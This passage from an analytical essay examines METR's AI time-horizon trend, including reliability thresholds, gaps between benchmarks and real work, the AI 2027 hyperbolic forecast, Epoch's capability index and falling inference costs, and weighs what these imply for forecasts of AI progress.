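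The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether an agent's chance of success falls exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth. A system with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 23 minutes. Kwa and colleagues measured a steeper drop than this model implies, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

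METR replies that the success threshold moves the line up or down but hardly affects its slope. In the 2025 data, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, and METR expects similar growth at higher thresholds. If so, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays each milestone by about eight months at the current pace. METR has not measured 99% horizons, which would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

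The professionals succeeded in 286 of 558 timed attempts at the longer tasks, or 51%. Some of the failed attempts may have been people giving up, but a 50% success rate is not an obviously low standard for these tasks.

A two-hour horizon means that a model has an even chance of success on two-hour tasks on average, but its chances vary from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of tasks near that length, always failed at about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Length therefore explains only part of what makes a task hard for AI. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, considers the whole approach flawed because it uses human time to measure difficulty. METR accepts that the relation between human time and difficulty for AI varies by subject, and expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to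 differ by several orders of magnitude. It found similar exponential trends in other subjects, though with different horizon lengths.

### Does success on tests carry over to real work?

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and come with an automatic test of success. Drawing on METR's own account, Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that they leave out other people to work with or compete against, limited resources, and mistakes that have consequences. He also argues that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers.

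Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the surroundings change during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. Even the messiest tasks were far tidier than most jobs.

METR also tested the models on real problems from its own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve these problems as the people who maintained the code, and the models' results matched the contractors' times. METR therefore advises readers to compare a two-hour task with two hours of a new employee's work.

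Data from AI companies show a larger gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal figures from Google and OpenAI to estimate the longest real research tasks their models can complete with 80% success: about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If the companies measured task length by the pace of their own experienced staff, the difference in speed between contractors and those staff would account for a factor of 5 to 18, leaving a two- to eightfold gap.

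Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports large gains on longer tasks. From March to October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These figures agree better than they seem to. Fitting a logistic curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is rough because each curve has only two points, but it shows how success on long projects can rise quickly while reliability on short ones hardly improves. METR's reply about the threshold, that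 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, may not hold for real work.

Progress also varies with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. METR's November evaluation included some tasks that depend on judgment, such as designing new tests of AI. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, and that they usually matched or beat skilled people at coding and optimization.

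### A forecast with infinity built in

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, used METR's trend to estimate when AI would outperform the best programmers. It gave much of the weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings take 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. This is hyperbolic growth, as in the formula for world population.

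The infinite value follows from the 10% assumption, regardless of the data on current ability. The table gives the time each curve takes to reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year.

| Starting horizon | Each doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 49 months | 31 months |
| One second | 103 months | 41 months |

On the accelerating curve, a model that starts 3,600 times lower arrives only ten months later. The physicist who blogs as titotal made this a central point of a critique in June 2025. He also argued that the curve fitted the earlier data poorly and that the authors had given little evidence for the 10%. METR's comparison supports him on the fit, since an exponential matched the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did.

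An infinite time horizon is less absurd than an infinite population. Kwa and colleagues note that a fully general AI could technically have an infinite time horizon, since no task would be too long for it. *AI 2027* could also argue that an AI able to manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. Both arguments give a reason for the curve to bend upward eventually, but neither justifies the 10% figure, on which the date depends.

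The measurements since then aren't precise enough to show whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. Starting from one hour in March 2025, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives 22 hours for November 2026. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the result is 48 hours. METR's 27 hours is closer to the constant rate. The published scenario was faster than either curve. According to Naam, its chart had AI completing software tasks by late 2026 that take people months.

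The AI Futures Project accepted some of the criticism and, at the end of 2025, released a new model that put the full automation of coding several years later. In November 2026, after METR studied unpublished data from Anthropic, the project moved its dates earlier. Zvi agrees with the direction of that change but warns that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change when something happens.

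### Other tests show the same speed-up

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on many tests, so it depends less on METR's choice of tasks. Epoch AI found that the best models' scores rose by about 6 points a year until companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by about 14 points a year after that.

Naam describes a rule of thumb that connects the two measures. Among the models METR tested, a gain of five ECI points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every ten months if the ECI rises 6 points a year, and every 4.3 months if it rises 14. METR's series shows a similar change, from about seven months to 3.6. The agreement is reassuring but not independent, since the rule comes from the models METR tested and both measures rely on questions with checkable answers. The ECI also has no natural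 unit, so a straight line on the index doesn't show that usefulness grows steadily.

Progress may have sped up further inside Anthropic. METR found that the company's own index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

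Part of the speed-up could be temporary. Companies train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training procedure rewards the successful ones. At first this used a small share of training computation, so companies could raise the share quickly, but they can't keep raising it forever. METR's data showed no slowdown through November 2026.

### Cheaper at a fixed level, dearer at the top

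Unlike Kurzweil's curve, the time horizon measures what the best models can do regardless of price, so part of its growth may come from higher spending. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) separated gains in ability from higher spending using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They recorded what each model cost to run on a set of test questions, then estimated how that cost changed over time among models with equal scores.

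Among the best-value models, the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Better algorithms accounted for about a threefold reduction a year, more than cheaper chips or stronger competition between sellers. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

A five- to tenfold fall in price each year means a dollar buys twice as much AI work at a fixed standard every 3.6 to 5.2 months. That is more than twice as fast as even Kurzweil's formula predicted for computation in these years. However, the record is only 19 months long, and companies can train a model to score well on a particular test without making it as useful as an older model with the same score.

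Over the same period, the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and produced much longer chains of reasoning. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, scores on the science test improved only about half as fast. Higher spending made much less difference on tests of mathematics and programming. METR's tasks are mostly programming, so its curve may depend less on rising running costs than scores on tests of scientific knowledge do, though companies still have to pay for increasingly large training runs.

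### A short record of ability or a long record of cost?

The random-walk formula for technology costs gives a rough estimate of how much a short record increases forecast error. Applying it to AI ability optimistically assumes that shocks are as regular as those of ordinary technologies. For a forecast three years ahead, to 2029, the typical error is only about 15% larger with seven years of data than with 37, and 36% larger with just the three years since growth sped up. For a forecast 19 years ahead, to 2045, the error is 57% larger with seven years of data and 120% larger with three. METR's series is therefore long enough to be useful for Kurzweil's 2029 date but gives little help with his 2045 date.

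Measuring ability directly also removes the need to estimate the brain's computing power, which is a much larger source of error. Kurzweil's estimates differ by a factor of up to 100,000, which would take about 28 years to cross at the current rate of improvement in AI chips. The 41-fold gap between benchmarks and real work at Google would take about 19 months to cross at METR's current rate, if the gap stays the same size.

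METR's chart now has some of the influence that Moore's law once had. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI companies compete over their time-horizon scores, and investors study the chart for signs of a slowdown. As with Moore's law, the competition may help keep the trend going. It also gives companies a reason to improve their models at the kind of task METR measures, even if the models don't improve as much at other work.

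The curve may become impossible to extend before AI reaches the levels that matter most, because longer tasks take more human hours to time. METR's first suite used 2,529 hours of human work, which would cover only 15 tasks of one working month each, with one person attempting each task. Price-performance doesn't have this problem, since anyone can divide a new chip's speed by its price. Company records of real work could replace some of the timed tests, but OpenAI's series began only in January 2026, and the company has already changed its method once.
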